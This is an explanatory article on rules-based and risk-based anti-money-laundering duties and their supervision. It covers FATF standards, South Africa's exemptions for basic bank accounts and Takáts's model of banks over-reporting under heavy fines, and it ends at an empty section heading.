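# Risk-based and rules-based supervision of financial crime controls

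## How rules and risk-based duties differ

Most countries require banks, and a range of other businesses, to help the authorities find criminal money. The businesses must learn who their customers are, monitor what they do and report anything suspicious. A supervisor, usually a public authority, checks that they do so. Governments set these duties in two ways. Under a rules-based approach, the government specifies the checks, down to the documents a bank must see and the size of payment it must report. Under a risk-based approach, the government requires each firm to judge how risky each customer is and to check high-risk customers more thoroughly than low-risk ones. Since the 1990s, many governments have moved towards the risk-based approach.

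### Why banks look for criminal money

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime so that they seem to come from a lawful source. In an example from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), a drug trafficker might buy a restaurant and mix the drug money with what the diners pay, so that the restaurant seems to be doing well. Interpol's *Money laundering* lists shell companies (companies with no real business), intermediaries and money transmitters among the channels that gangs use to move funds around the world.

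Governments that want to stop money laundering need information from the businesses that handle the payments, such as banks, car dealers, estate agents and casinos, whose staff may notice something odd when the police cannot. But a bank gains little by reporting its customers, who bring in its profits and would resent it. Unger and van Waarden (2009) compare the American and Dutch systems in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* and conclude that businesses are unlikely to volunteer information, so governments have to compel them by law to provide it.

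The duty applies to many businesses besides banks. The international anti-money-laundering standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, also cover casinos, estate agents, dealers in precious metals and stones, lawyers, notaries, accountants, cryptocurrency businesses, and firms that set up companies and trusts for other people.

Customer due diligence is at the centre of the duty. The firm identifies the customer, verifies the identity, establishes the purpose of the relationship, and then monitors it. When a small building company opens a business account, for example, the bank records the company's name and the people who own and control it, checks them against the company register and their passports, asks what sums to expect and from whom, and later compares the payments with the answers. If the owners expected a few thousand pounds a month from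 local householders, but large transfers start to arrive from abroad and leave the same day, the bank asks why. If it gets no good explanation, it sends the authorities a suspicious activity report.

Simplified due diligence is a lighter version of these checks for lower-risk customers. The bank might ask fewer questions about a pensioner's basic account, for example, and review it less often. Enhanced due diligence is a heavier version for higher-risk customers. If a company is owned through a chain of other companies in several countries, the bank would look for evidence of where the money came from and examine payments more closely. The two approaches differ on how much lighter or heavier the checks should be, and for which customers.

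Banks are normally supervised by a financial regulator or the central bank, while lawyers and accountants are often supervised by their own professional body. Inspectors, called examiners in the United States, read a firm's policies, open a sample of customer files and ask why a given customer got particular checks. According to FATF's *Guidance on Risk-Based Supervision* (2021), supervisors should also help firms understand their risks, and should act where they find deficiencies.

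### Rules and standards

Scholars of legislation distinguish rules from standards. A rule is a precise requirement, such as "report every cash deposit above $10,000", whose breach anyone can see without exercising judgement. A standard is a general requirement, such as "take reasonable care", that someone must interpret case by case. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) defines the difference entirely by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or an official decides what a standard requires afterwards. In the paper's example, lawmakers can set a rule by listing the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, or set a standard by forbidding the release of "hazardous substances" and leaving a court to decide after a leak whether the substance was hazardous.

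The word "standard" can be confusing because engineers use it in the opposite sense, to mean a highly specific norm. The international standard, set out in the FATF Recommendations (FATF, 2012; last amended June 2026), contains both specific and general requirements.

Kaplow's central finding in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) is that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret, both for the people deciding how to act and for those who judge them later. Legislators bear the cost of drafting a rule once, but firms and inspectors bear the cost of interpreting a standard every time they apply it. A large bank makes thousands of decisions about customers, which on cost alone would favour rules. However, money launderers study the rules and change their habits, so drafting a rule once is seldom enough. Standards also have a political advantage because, as Unger and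 van Waarden observe, a parliament can agree more easily on a broad norm than on its details.

A risk-based duty is a kind of standard. A duty to "apply checks in proportion to the risk" has no definite content until someone decides how risky a particular customer is. The bank's staff decide this when they open the account. An inspector decides it again, perhaps two years later and perhaps after the police have arrested the customer, and only the inspector's decision can lead to a penalty.

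Rules and standards differ by degree, and a law's wording does not settle which one it is. Suppose a law forbids hazardous releases in general terms, but everyone knows that the courts will follow a recent government study of which substances are dangerous. Kaplow counts that law as essentially a rule, because people can look up the answer beforehand. Similarly, if a supervisor publishes a list of high-risk countries and banks know that inspectors go by it, the list works as a rule even if the statute's wording is risk-based.

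Over a long period, English common law judges gave fairly precise meanings to the broad phrases "due diligence" and "reasonable care", one decision at a time. Unger and van Waarden think the same may happen in money laundering law, where litigation would replace the risk-based approach with precise rules set by courts instead of governments.

Rules can draw finer distinctions than standards. A person applying a standard is free to weigh every circumstance, but nobody has time to do so. Kaplow points out that tax codes and many safety regulations draw far more distinctions than a jury would if it were simply asked to decide the right tax bill or the right safety precautions. Similarly, a bank that sorts its customers into low, medium and high risk, and treats everyone within a band identically, may be meeting its risk-based duty while drawing fewer distinctions than many rulebooks do.

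### Two things called "risk-based"

Unger and van Waarden explain the risk-based approach with a red light at a pedestrian crossing. If the light is a rule, anyone who crosses on red commits an offence, even on an empty road. Such a rule makes sense if the authority knows better than the pedestrian when it is safe to cross, which it does here because it also controls the lights that stop the cars.

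A risk-based duty is like letting pedestrians decide when it is safe to cross a road. A red light then serves as a warning, and the police fine only the plainly reckless, such as a drunk who cannot judge the traffic. This depends on pedestrians being able to estimate the danger and having an interest in not getting hit.

The police can also take a risk-based approach to enforcing the original rule, without changing the pedestrian's duty. They cannot stand at every light. They could check a random selection or fine whomever they happen to see, but under a risk-based approach they concentrate on the most dangerous places and times, such as a blind bend, a home for elderly people who cross slowly, the end of the school day, or closing time at the pubs.

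In financial crime control, "risk-based" describes both how a firm chooses its checks and how a supervisor chooses which firms to inspect, how often and how closely. FATF's guidance distinguishes these two uses and also applies the term to a government's decision about which kinds of business the law should cover. The idea came from auditors of large corporations, who could not check every record and learned to focus on the points where mistakes or fraud were likely and would do serious damage.

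Supervision can be risk-based while banks' duties are rules-based, or the reverse. A supervisor may send its inspectors mainly to the riskier banks and have them check for breaches of fixed rules. It may also tell banks to use their judgement but inspect them all on the same cycle with the same checklist. The banks' duty is then risk-based in law but close to rules-based in practice. Supervisors can do this unintentionally. FATF describes the move away from rules-based supervision as slow and difficult because it requires a change in supervisory culture.

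Under a risk-based duty, a firm assesses risk and someone else has to assess the firm's judgement, which Unger and van Waarden call "double risk assessment". In a bank, for example, staff assess whether a transaction could be laundering, and state inspectors then assess how likely the staff are to have got it right. Police do something similar on the street when they estimate whether small children, teenagers and elderly people are able and willing to judge the traffic, and vary their response accordingly. Because fining a small child is pointless, the authorities give road safety lessons in school or post a crossing guard instead.

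A risk-based duty is much harder to enforce than a rule. To enforce the $10,000 rule, an inspector compares the cash deposits with the reports and notes any that are missing. To enforce a risk-based duty, the inspector has to judge whether a sensible bank, knowing what this one knew at the time, would have treated the customer the same way, which requires understanding the business about as well as the bank's own staff do.

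A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic gets hurt, but when a bank misjudges a customer, the harm falls on other people and the bank has usually earned its fees. Without a penalty, the bank has little reason to judge carefully. A heavy penalty gives it reason to judge in whatever way avoids the penalty, which may be a poor way of finding money launderers.

### The case for each approach

Rules give certainty, because a bank can work out in advance what it must do and what that will cost. They also give equal treatment. Every firm must meet the same precise standard, and two customers who deposit the same sum should get the same response at any branch of any bank. Rules are simple to enforce, and a firm can answer any accusation by showing that it followed them. The early anti-money-laundering laws in most countries took this form, partly because governments wanted every possible laundering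 transaction reported and did not want to rely on bankers' discretion.

But launderers also know the rules and can plan around them. Someone with $45,000 in cash can make five deposits of $9,000, a practice known as smurfing, and no bank has to report any of them under the $10,000 rule. The threshold also triggers reports on people who have done nothing wrong. Unger and van Waarden imagine a grandmother who buys her grandson a car with €20,000 in cash that she had saved under her pillow, which is unusual but innocent. Firms bear the cost of reporting such cases, and investigators have to sort through them.

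Under a risk-based duty, a clerk who notices five deposits of $9,000 can report them because they fall just short of the threshold. The main argument for such duties is that bank employees see transactions every day and learn to spot tricks and unusual activity, while a rule-writer has to foresee them all. Vague wording can also help. When the American authorities introduced a duty to report "suspicious" activity in 1996, they deliberately left the word undefined so that launderers could not plan around it and banks would have to stay alert.

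Risk-based duties also save effort, since a firm that need not check everyone equally can spend its time on the few customers who warrant it. FATF adds that lighter treatment of low-risk customers helps bring more people into the formal financial system, where their payments leave a record. Some supporters also argue that a government shows firms respect by asking for their judgement, and may get more willing compliance in return.

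Firms have less certainty under risk-based duties. Two banks can assess the same customer in good faith and reach opposite conclusions, and a third may assess the customer carelessly. The government also finds it harder to prove that a report was wrong or missing than it did under a threshold. Unger and van Waarden add a point from the legal scholar Richard Posner, that people who are unsure what the law requires may take precautions they do not need. A bank can face a large penalty for reporting too little but little or no penalty for reporting too much, so the cautious course is to report more. If a bank reported every transaction, its reports would have no value because they would not distinguish suspicious transactions from the rest.

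How much banks report seems to depend on their surroundings as well as on the wording of the duty. Unger and van Waarden found that after broadly similar reforms, reporting rose in the United States and fell in the Netherlands.

### Three alleged failures

Critics say that risk-based duties have in practice led to tick-box compliance, in which firms complete checks so that they can show them to an inspector, whether or not the checks reduce crime. For example, a bank might ask a customer of thirty years for a new copy of her passport, even though its staff have no doubt who she is, because an inspector will look for the copy in her file. This criticism is awkward for supporters of the approach because FATF promotes risk-based supervision as a way to "move beyond a tick-box approach".

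Critics also complain that supervisors' expectations conflict. Under the same law, one inspector may accept a bank's lighter checks on small local charities and another may cite them as a breach.

The remaining complaint is defensive conservatism, which means doing more than the law or the risk requires, or refusing customers, to avoid blame. DNB, the Dutch central bank, has reported that banks in the Netherlands tightened their policies on accepting and dropping customers while their reports of unusual transactions rose sharply. These changes were defensive only to the extent that the banks went beyond what the risk called for.

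## The international standard and how a bank applies it

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publishes the international standard, but it cannot fine a bank or read its files. Governments in more than 200 jurisdictions write the standard into their own laws and appoint supervisors to enforce it. They take it seriously partly because FATF publishes lists of countries with serious gaps in their controls. The risk-based approach entered the standard as an option in 2003 and became an obligation in 2012. In February 2025 FATF told governments more firmly to let banks do less where the risk is lower.

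### From an option to an obligation

FATF issued its first recommendations in 1990 and revised them extensively in 2003, adding several risk-based principles. De Koker (2008), in *Money laundering and terror financing risk management of low risk financial products*, explains that governments could then let banks vary their checks with the risk, or require the same checks for everyone and add heavier ones for high-risk customers. A country with uniform checks still met the standard, but its banks could not do less for any customer.

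FATF used monetary thresholds to define much of the lighter treatment it allowed. A country could relax the checks on a life insurance policy with an annual premium of $1,000 or less. A bank could skip due diligence on someone without an account who made a one-off transaction of up to $15,000, unless it suspected wrongdoing.

De Koker points out that FATF's examples mix two meanings of "low risk". A pension policy that nobody can cash in early or borrow against is hard to launder money through. Small one-off payments are easy to launder money through, but each involves little money, and examining every one would be expensive and invasive. Here "low risk" means that governments tolerate some laundering. So two people can disagree about the same customer only because one is thinking of how likely abuse is and the other of how much harm it would do.

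FATF (2007) published guidance on the risk-based approach in June of that year, after many requests, and wrote it with representatives of banks and securities firms. Its main argument was that the approach directs resources so that "the greatest risks receive the highest attention". Suppose a bank has 50,000 customers and ten compliance staff, working a total of 16,000 hours a year. If the staff divide their time equally, each customer gets about 19 minutes. If they instead spend eight hours on each of the 1,000 customers the bank considers riskiest, they still have nearly ten minutes for each of the others. The benefit depends entirely on whether the bank has identified the riskiest customers correctly.

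FATF's guidance described broad principles and left each country to work out its own arrangements with its banks. It dealt mostly with money laundering, because the risk-based approach fits terrorist financing badly. A terrorist group may move very small sums, which a bank would normally treat as least risky, and some of the money is honestly earned. Banks therefore depend on intelligence from the authorities and on screening customers' names against official lists, which is closer to following a rule.

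FATF revised the Recommendations again in February 2012 and, according to FATF (2025), made the risk-based approach mandatory. *Recommendation 1*, in its 2012 wording, required governments to assess the risks facing the country and keep the assessment up to date. Firms had to do the same for their own business, write the assessment down and be able to show its basis. Supervisors had to review the firms' assessments when necessary. FATF cautioned that this much discretion suits sectors with more experience and capacity.

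The standard obliged countries to require enhanced measures where risks were higher, but it only provided that they "may decide to allow" simplified ones where risks were lower. Countries could generally exempt a whole type of business or activity only in "strictly limited" circumstances and where the risk was "proven" to be low. A government could therefore comply fully without ever permitting simplified measures, and a bank allowed to use them could choose not to. Only doing too little breached the standard, so some of the pull towards defensive conservatism came from the text itself.

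FATF's *Guidance for a Risk-Based Approach for the Banking Sector* (2014) repeated the case for flexibility, this time for banks. A draft that FATF circulated while preparing it accepted that failures can still happen under a risk-based approach. On that view, a laundering case at a bank does not by itself show that the bank neglected its duties.

### What changed in 2025

FATF (2025) linked its most recent revision to its 2021 stocktake. The stocktake found that when countries apply the risk-based approach badly, the results can include financial exclusion, undue targeting of non-profit organisations, and "de-risking", in which banks drop whole groups of customers instead of managing the risk they pose. About 1.4 billion people still had no bank account. After a public consultation that drew more than 140 responses, FATF changed Recommendation 1 in February 2025.

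The most visible change, and probably the least important, was to require measures "proportionate" to the risk instead of "commensurate" with it. CFATF's *Revisions to Recommendation 1* (2025), a set of slides from FATF's Caribbean counterpart, defines both words the same way, as describing a measure that fits the level of risk and effectively reduces it.

FATF also amended its standard to require countries to allow and encourage simplified measures in lower-risk cases, replacing the wording "may decide to allow". Governments should also identify areas of lower risk and give firms guidance on what simpler checks might look like. Firms must consider varying their measures with the type and level of risk. An exemption now requires an "assessed" low risk instead of a "proven" one. Opening an account remotely counts as a sign of possible higher risk unless the bank has taken steps to reduce that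 risk.

The amendment that most directly affects inspectors requires supervisors to consider the steps a firm has taken to reduce its risks, as well as the risks themselves. FATF's reason was that a supervisor who considers only the risks may push firms into overcompliance. For example, a bank that serves many money transfer businesses seems high-risk, but less so if it caps their transfers and checks their books every month.

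The change has limits. CFATF notes that countries need not write "encourage" into law, and can meet the requirement by issuing guidance or talking to firms. A bank must consider lighter checks but can still decide against them. The standard still favours caution, though less than before. FATF followed the revision with new guidance on financial inclusion later in the year.

### The duties that stayed fixed

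Under all of these versions, some duties have applied regardless of the bank's view of the customer. A bank may reduce its checks on a lower-risk customer but may not drop them unless the government has exempted that kind of business. It must do more where it finds a higher risk. It must stop using simplified measures as soon as it suspects money laundering or terrorist financing, however low the customer's rating. Where the Recommendations name an activity as high risk, the bank must do extra work but can decide how much.

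Under FATF's *Recommendation 10*, a bank that cannot complete customer due diligence must not open the account or carry out the transaction, and must end any existing relationship. It should also consider filing a suspicious activity report. This part of the standard works much like a rule, because an inspector can see from the file whether the bank opened an account for somebody it never identified. The ban on simplified measures when there is a suspicion is less clear-cut, since someone first has to decide whether the bank should have been suspicious.

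### From the national assessment to a customer's tier

The government first assesses where criminal money enters the country and how it moves. It might conclude, for example, that gangs mostly use cash-heavy businesses and companies with hidden owners. Under Recommendation 1, it should share its findings with firms and use them to decide where supervisors and police spend their time.

A bank then assesses the risks from its customers, the countries it deals with, its products and transactions, and its delivery channels, which are the ways customers reach it, such as a branch or an app. A regional bank with four hundred restaurant customers and hardly any foreign ones would give most of its attention to cash. In *Business risk assessments* (2022), the South African Reserve Bank expects banks to sort their risks on evidence and use the result to decide how many people and how much money the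 controls need. Senior management has to approve the resulting policies.

The bank next needs a way to rate each customer. The standard lists the kinds of factor to consider but prescribes no scores or weights. Some countries have supplied examples. In 2004 South Africa's Financial Intelligence Centre published a sample matrix that gave points for the type of product, the average balance and the type of customer, and sorted the totals into low, medium and high risk. De Koker records that it also put foreign countries into three classes. FATF members were in the safest class, except for the United States and the United Kingdom, which were in the middle class with countries outside FATF. Another government might well have ranked these countries differently.

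The hypothetical scorecard below is for a family restaurant opening a current account at its local branch. It multiplies each factor's rating, from 1 (lowest risk) to 5 (highest), by a weight and adds up the results. A total below 2 is low risk, 2 to 3.5 is medium and above 3.5 is high.

| Factor | Weight | Bank's rating | Weighted | Inspector's rating | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer type | 0.35 | 3 | 1.05 | 4 | 1.40 |
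| Country | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Product | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Channel | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 1.95 | | 2.30 |

With a score of 1.95, the restaurant is low risk. If national law allows simplified due diligence, the bank in this example checks the company register and the owners' identity documents, accepts their description of the business, and reviews the file in five years. With a score of 2.30, the restaurant is medium risk. The bank then also asks for recent accounts, records the owners' expected weekly cash deposits, compares actual deposits with that figure, and reviews the file every two years. A high-risk customer would also have to show where its money came from, and a senior manager would have to approve the account.

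Recommendation 1 allows a bank to use normal checks when it accepts a customer and enhanced checks when it monitors that customer's payments, or the other way round. The first combination makes sense for a restaurant, because its owners may be easy to identify while its cash is the main concern.

The bank cannot rely on the scorecard alone, because an average can hide a serious warning. A customer with the worst possible rating for channel and the best for everything else totals 1.60, which is well within the low-risk range. So the bank needs overrides for the fixed duties. A customer under suspicion cannot stay on simplified checks, even with a low total, and a customer whom the law puts in a high-risk category gets enhanced checks whatever the total.

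The bank also has to keep the rating up to date. If the restaurant told the bank to expect £3,000 a week in cash and starts paying in £9,000, staff should ask why and rate it again without waiting for the five-year review. The owners may have opened a second dining room. The bank should also review its rating method, for example by checking whether it had rated most of the customers it reported last year as low risk.

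### How an inspector can dispute the score

Suppose an inspector picks the restaurant's file from a sample. She thinks a business that takes cash all day deserves a 4 for customer type, and points out that the national assessment names cash-heavy businesses. The bank's staff answer that they read the national assessment and gave a 3 because most of this restaurant's diners pay by card and the family has banked at the branch for years. They recorded these reasons when they opened the account. They also followed a method that senior management had approved and did every check the low tier requires.

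Nobody has broken a rule, because no law in the example requires a score of 4 for restaurants or a weight of 0.35 for customer type. The inspector can only argue that the checks were out of proportion to the risk, and the two sides disagree about how large that risk was.

The restaurant's score is also just below the medium tier. One more point on any of the four factors would move it into that tier. Shifting 0.05 of weight from channel to customer type, with no change to the ratings, would do the same by raising the total to 2.05. The total depends on choices that sensible people could have made differently, even though quoting it to two decimal places makes it look like a measurement.

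If the police have since arrested the owner for selling drugs, the bank's choice of 3 will look careless, although the bank knew nothing of the drugs at the time. A fixed threshold, such as enhanced checks for any business that pays in more than £5,000 a week in cash, would settle the matter in minutes, but it would have the drawbacks of any threshold.

After such a dispute, a bank can protect itself by giving every restaurant a 4. This takes some staff time and means more paperwork for the restaurants. The 2025 amendment gives a supervisor grounds to object, because a bank that ignores card takings and long acquaintance is not matching its checks to the risk. But an inspector is unlikely to object, since that would mean criticising a bank for doing too much and taking some of the blame if one of those restaurants later turned out to be laundering money.

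### A fixed exemption and a general permission in South Africa

South Africa has tried both a precise exemption and a general permission to simplify customer checks for much the same kind of account. Its Financial Intelligence Centre Act of 2001 and the regulations under it were mainly rules-based, and required banks to collect and verify each customer's name, date of birth, identity number and home address.

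The trouble was proving an address. FinMark Trust's *Applying the Risk Based Approach* (2019) cites 2001 census figures showing that at least a third of households had no formal address. It adds that many poorer people prepaid for water, electricity and telephone, so they had no bills to show a bank. FinMark Trust promotes access to financial services and also commissioned de Koker's study.

The minister of finance therefore issued Exemption 17, which excused banks from verifying a customer's address if the account stayed within set limits. The banking industry helped draft it. Under the original version, a customer could withdraw or transfer up to 15,000 rand a day and hold a balance of up to 25,000 rand. Deposits could go above 5,000 rand a day only once a month, and never above 20,000. The customer could have only one such account at a bank, could not send money abroad and could not leave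 the account unused for more than 180 days.

When banks began to apply the new controls in 2003, many poor customers still did not get an account. De Koker and two colleagues reported that year that banks found the exemption unworkable. New accounts for this market mostly came with international debit cards, which broke the exemption's conditions because they could move money across the border. A customer who wanted a second product, such as an investment, had to go through the full checks. Many customers were contract workers with irregular pay, who could easily leave an account untouched for 180 days, while most banks normally waited five years before treating an account as dormant.

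The same limits let a launderer deposit 165,000 rand in a month, by making one deposit of 20,000 rand and 29 of 5,000. The exemption was precise, but its limits were too strict for its intended users and did not restrict everybody else enough.

In 2004 the government redrafted it, using that experience and surveys of what poor customers needed. The new version cut the limits on withdrawals, transfers and payments to 5,000 rand a day and 25,000 a month. It allowed card purchases abroad and cash withdrawals in neighbouring countries within the rand currency area, and dropped the 180-day condition. If a balance went over 25,000 rand, the bank had to block withdrawals until it had completed the normal checks.

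Four large banks and the Postbank then launched a basic account called Mzansi. In a 2007 survey, 10% of South African adults, more than three million people, said they had one, and most users said it was the first account they had opened. De Koker thinks this growth would have been impossible without relaxing the identification rules. The growth cannot be attributed to the redrafted exemption alone, because the banks also introduced a new product and launched it jointly, but they had offered few accounts like it under the old limits.

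Police and regulators worried that criminals were using exempt accounts. De Koker interviewed bank staff and law enforcement officers between November 2007 and April 2008. The bank staff said that criminals abused exempt accounts proportionally less often than standard accounts, and for much smaller sums. Some officers had been calling any cheap account "Mzansi", and a handful of cases had alarmed them. When they compared those cases with crime in ordinary accounts, they generally agreed that the level was low. The evidence is weak because it covers only detected abuse and many banks kept no separate figures for exempt accounts, but it suggests that the limits had not left an obvious gap in the controls.

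The exemption never fully protected banks. They still had to ask for more information from a customer who seemed to pose a particularly high risk, and could still be sued under common law for opening an account carelessly. But a bank that kept an account within the limits knew that no inspector could fault it over the address.

### What the banks wanted instead

South Africa then moved to the approach that FATF had made compulsory. Under the Financial Intelligence Centre Amendment Act of 2017, each bank had to assess its own risks and choose its checks accordingly. The South African Government's *Minister Malusi Gigaba on amending regulations and withdraws exemptions* announced that notices published on 29 September 2017 had withdrawn the fixed exemptions. A bank could still decide not to verify the address of a poor customer with a small account, but the bank itself now had to justify the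 decision.

*Financial Intelligence Centre Amendment Act* (Symington, 2016) reports what banks, supervisors and others expected some months before the law took effect. It draws on 27 interviews, three workshops and a set of questionnaires. Participants mostly welcomed the end of inflexible rules but were much less sure that they would use their new freedom. Of the 12 who returned the questionnaire, three thought that losing the exemptions would affect how they complied or lead to more conservative checks, two thought it would not, six answered "maybe" and one left the question blank. Twelve responses are too few to represent the banking system, but the uncertainty in them fits what people said in the interviews.

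Participants feared that supervisors would review a bank's method after it had been in use for some time and might find that it fell short of unwritten expectations. Some said that large penalties had already pushed institutions towards very conservative procedures. Others reported that officials had given different institutions different guidance on the same matters. This complaint about conflicting expectations arose while the country still had detailed rules.

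Everyone in the study wanted guidance, and they liked the idea of having an industry body write it with the government's endorsement, as one already did in Britain. Banks did not think they could rely on the guidance without that endorsement. Symington argued that guidance should make supervisors' expectations easier to predict without becoming "quasi law". The banks wanted to keep their discretion and some of the protection that Exemption 17 had given them. These wishes conflict, because once supervisors have endorsed a description of an acceptable low-risk account, a cautious bank will follow it to the letter. The study warned against creating a "safe haven" that institutions would apply mindlessly.

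The South African government accepted part of the argument, saying in *Minister signs FIC Amendment Act into operation* that the new approach meant fewer regulations but more guidance on what supervisors expected.

Two years after the change, FinMark Trust reported that most institutions offering low-value products to poorer customers had been "very slow" to adopt the risk-based approach. It gave no figures, and it had a reason to be impatient because it campaigns for wider access. South Africa had also not yet finished its national risk assessment, so banks were assessing their own risks without the government findings they were supposed to start from. FinMark Trust found no definitive data showing that low-value accounts and money transfers were high risk, and urged institutions to treat them as low risk if they had suitable controls.

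South Africa's experience also complicates the criticism that risk-based duties produce tick-box compliance. Symington and FinMark Trust both use "tick-box" to describe the old regime, in which staff collected copies of identity documents and proofs of address because the regulations listed them. The 2017 law was meant to end this habit, but the slow start suggests that removing the list was not enough to do so.

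A precise exemption can also fail, even when banks know exactly what it permits. The international standard allows lighter identification for payments below 1,000 dollars or euros. CGAP, a group that works on financial services for poor people, reports that large banks do not use this exemption for cross-border payments because its design has left countries with different rules. The limit is easy to apply within one country, but a bank that sends money to forty countries has to know each country's version of the rule, and finds it simpler to run the full checks on every payment.

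## The United States and the Netherlands compared, 1996 to 2008

South African banks were slow to use their new discretion, and some people who worked with them blamed fear of penalties. Economists have studied the same fear through suspicious activity reports, which governments count every year. In 1996 the United States told banks to report whatever they found suspicious, and in 2005 the Netherlands introduced a similar duty. American banks filed four times as many reports in 2007 as in 2000. Dutch firms other than money transfer companies filed half as many in 2007 as in 2005. Fines were far heavier in the United States, and in one economic model, heavy fines can lead to more reports but less information.

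### How fines can dilute information

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, named the problem of excessive reporting after the fable of the boy whose false alarms led people to ignore him when the wolf came. In his model, the bank reports truthfully, but it monitors and reports only if the government gives it a reason to.

The model covers a single payment, which may or may not be laundering. The bank can spend money on monitoring the payment, which gives it a hint, such as an odd pattern of deposits, that is right more often than wrong but never certain. A bank that has monitored the payment can then file a report, at a further cost. The government sees whether the bank filed a report and decides how hard to investigate. If it proves laundering and the bank filed no report, it fines the bank.

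A short report cannot convey everything the branch staff know about a customer, so the government learns that the bank was suspicious but not how suspicious. Nobody can check this afterwards, because a court cannot recreate how the payment looked on the day. The government therefore cannot fine a bank for ignoring a strong suspicion or for reporting a weak one. It can only fine the bank for failing to report a payment that later turned out to be criminal. American law formally punishes banks for lacking proper reporting procedures, but Takáts points out that those procedures are judged by whether they caught the payments that look suspicious in hindsight.

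Banks are not fined for reporting innocent customers. One of the false alarms in the United States concerned Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate.

If the fine is very low, the bank saves money by not monitoring at all. A moderate fine makes it monitor payments and report only the suspicious ones. If the fine is very high, the bank reports every payment, because there is a small chance that even an ordinary-looking one will lead to the fine. Investigators then learn nothing from the reports, which still cost money to produce. As the fine rises, successful prosecutions therefore increase at first and then fall back to where they started. Takáts calls this an "information Laffer curve", after the curve in economics that shows tax revenue rising and then falling as the tax rate goes up.

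This goes against the usual economics of crime, in which a heavier penalty deters more offenders. Here the penalty falls on the informant and changes what the informant reports.

### The arithmetic of a report

A simple inequality captures the bank's choice. It is an illustration and leaves out much of the model, although Takáts's formula for the highest useful fine has the same form. Let p be the probability, in the bank's view, that a payment is laundering. Let q be the chance that the authorities would catch the bank if it missed a real case, F the fine, and c the cost of filing a report. Staying silent costs the bank p × q × F on average, and reporting costs c. The bank should report when

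p > c/(qF)

Suppose a report costs a bank $50 and the chance of being caught failing to report laundering is 0.1. With a fine of $1 million, the bank reports any payment with more than a 0.0005 (1 in 2,000) chance of being laundering. With a fine of $25 million, the threshold drops to 0.00002 (1 in 50,000).

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments, of which 100 are laundering. Monitoring costs $10 a payment and correctly classifies nine in ten payments of each kind, so it flags 90 of the laundering payments and 9,990 innocent ones. A flagged payment has about a 1 in 112 chance of being laundering, and an unflagged one about 1 in 9,000. If the police have time to investigate 1,000 reports chosen at random, the outcome depends on the size of the fine.

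| Fine for each missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Laundering payments among the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $167,000 | Does not monitor | 0 | None, as there are no reports |
| About $167,000 to $4.5 million | Reports flagged payments | 10,080 | About 9 |
| Above about $4.5 million | Reports every payment | 100,000 | 1 |

At $25 million, it makes sense for the bank to report the 89,920 unflagged payments. Doing so costs about $4.5 million and saves an expected $25 million in fines on the ten laundering payments among them.

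Compliance officers don't estimate probabilities to five decimal places, so the exact thresholds mean little. The direction in which the thresholds move matters more, and it depends on q and c as well as the fine. If the police investigate more vigorously, q rises and the bank reports more, even if the fine stays the same. If software cuts c, the cost of a report, from $50 to $2, this has the same effect on the threshold as multiplying the fine by 25.

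This led Takáts to the unusual advice that fines should come down when laundering becomes more harmful, because governments then investigate it harder, which already puts more pressure on banks. He thought the United States was wrong to raise fines under the Patriot Act, the security law passed after the attacks of September 2001. He suggested charging banks a fee for each report. In the illustration, a fee of $1,200 would bring the threshold back to 1 in 2,000 even with a $25 million fine. The government could return the money to the banking industry, since the fee works by making each report expensive, not by raising revenue. He also suggested a period free of fines for banks with a good reporting record.

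### Extra documents and refused customers

A bank faces much the same choice when it decides whether to ask a customer for another document. Now c is the cost of asking, and p is the chance that the customer turns out to be a criminal and the missing document counts against the bank. Asking costs the bank little because the customer does most of the work. If a clerk needs $5 worth of time to request and file a utility bill, and the fine is still $25 million, the bank should ask whenever p exceeds 1 in 5 million. The customer may lose an afternoon looking for the bill, but that time costs the bank nothing.

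When the bank considers turning a customer away, c is the profit it would give up. If an account earns the bank $100 a year and the fine is $1 million, the bank should close the account when the chance of laundering is above 1 in 1,000. With a $25 million fine, that threshold falls to 1 in 25,000. The bank therefore drops customers who bring in little profit first, whether or not they are riskier than others.

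Two years later, a bank can produce a photocopy of a customer's passport, but it cannot prove that it thought carefully about the customer and found nothing odd. A bank that fears a penalty therefore has good reason to spend its money on whatever it can put in a file, so a duty to use judgement can end in tick-box compliance. Surplus documents burden customers and the staff who chase them, but they do not swamp the police as surplus reports do.

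Takáts sees the same behaviour wherever the law punishes people for disclosing too little but not for disclosing too much. For example, manufacturers add warnings to their products until customers stop reading them. He also cites a finding that the average annual filing of a large American company grew from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000, though companies also became larger and more complicated over that period.

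### A supervisor who can judge effort

In Takáts's model, the government learns about a bank only from the bank's reports and from the cases the bank missed. Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro (2008), in *The Risk Based Approach in the New European Anti-Money Laundering Legislation*, added a supervisor who can inspect the bank.

In their model, the number of useful reports depends on how hard the bank tries and how sophisticated the local launderers are, but the government sees only the number. A lazy bank facing clumsy launderers may produce as few useful reports as a diligent bank facing clever ones, and can always claim to be the diligent one. This claim is easier to make under a risk-based approach, because the bank designs its own controls.

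The government uses both rewards and penalties. It rates each bank on its useful reports, and a good rating might reduce the bank's tax bill. If the number of useful reports is low, the government may send the supervisor to find out why. If she concludes that the laundering was easy to spot, the bank pays a penalty. The probability that she is right must be above one half, since at one half her judgment would be no better than chance.

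Employing a supervisor is worth the expense only if the maximum penalty is large enough, and a supervisor with better judgement needs a smaller maximum. A government with good supervisors can therefore use lighter fines and still get careful work from banks, provided that improving supervision does not cost too much. This matters most for risk-based duties, which are harder to inspect.

Unger and van Waarden were sceptical because supervisors may be just as unsure as banks about what counts as suspicious. Supervisors may also play safe by letting banks report too much or overrate the risk posed by restaurants, and they may come to sympathise with the firms they visit. The government would then need somebody to supervise the supervisors, and Unger and van Waarden counted seven layers of control over American company accounts after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

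Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro also allow for banks that close a service because the duty costs them more than they earn from a region or a type of customer. They measure success by the number of useful reports, so the measure leaves out the people who lose their accounts.

### Reporting in the two countries

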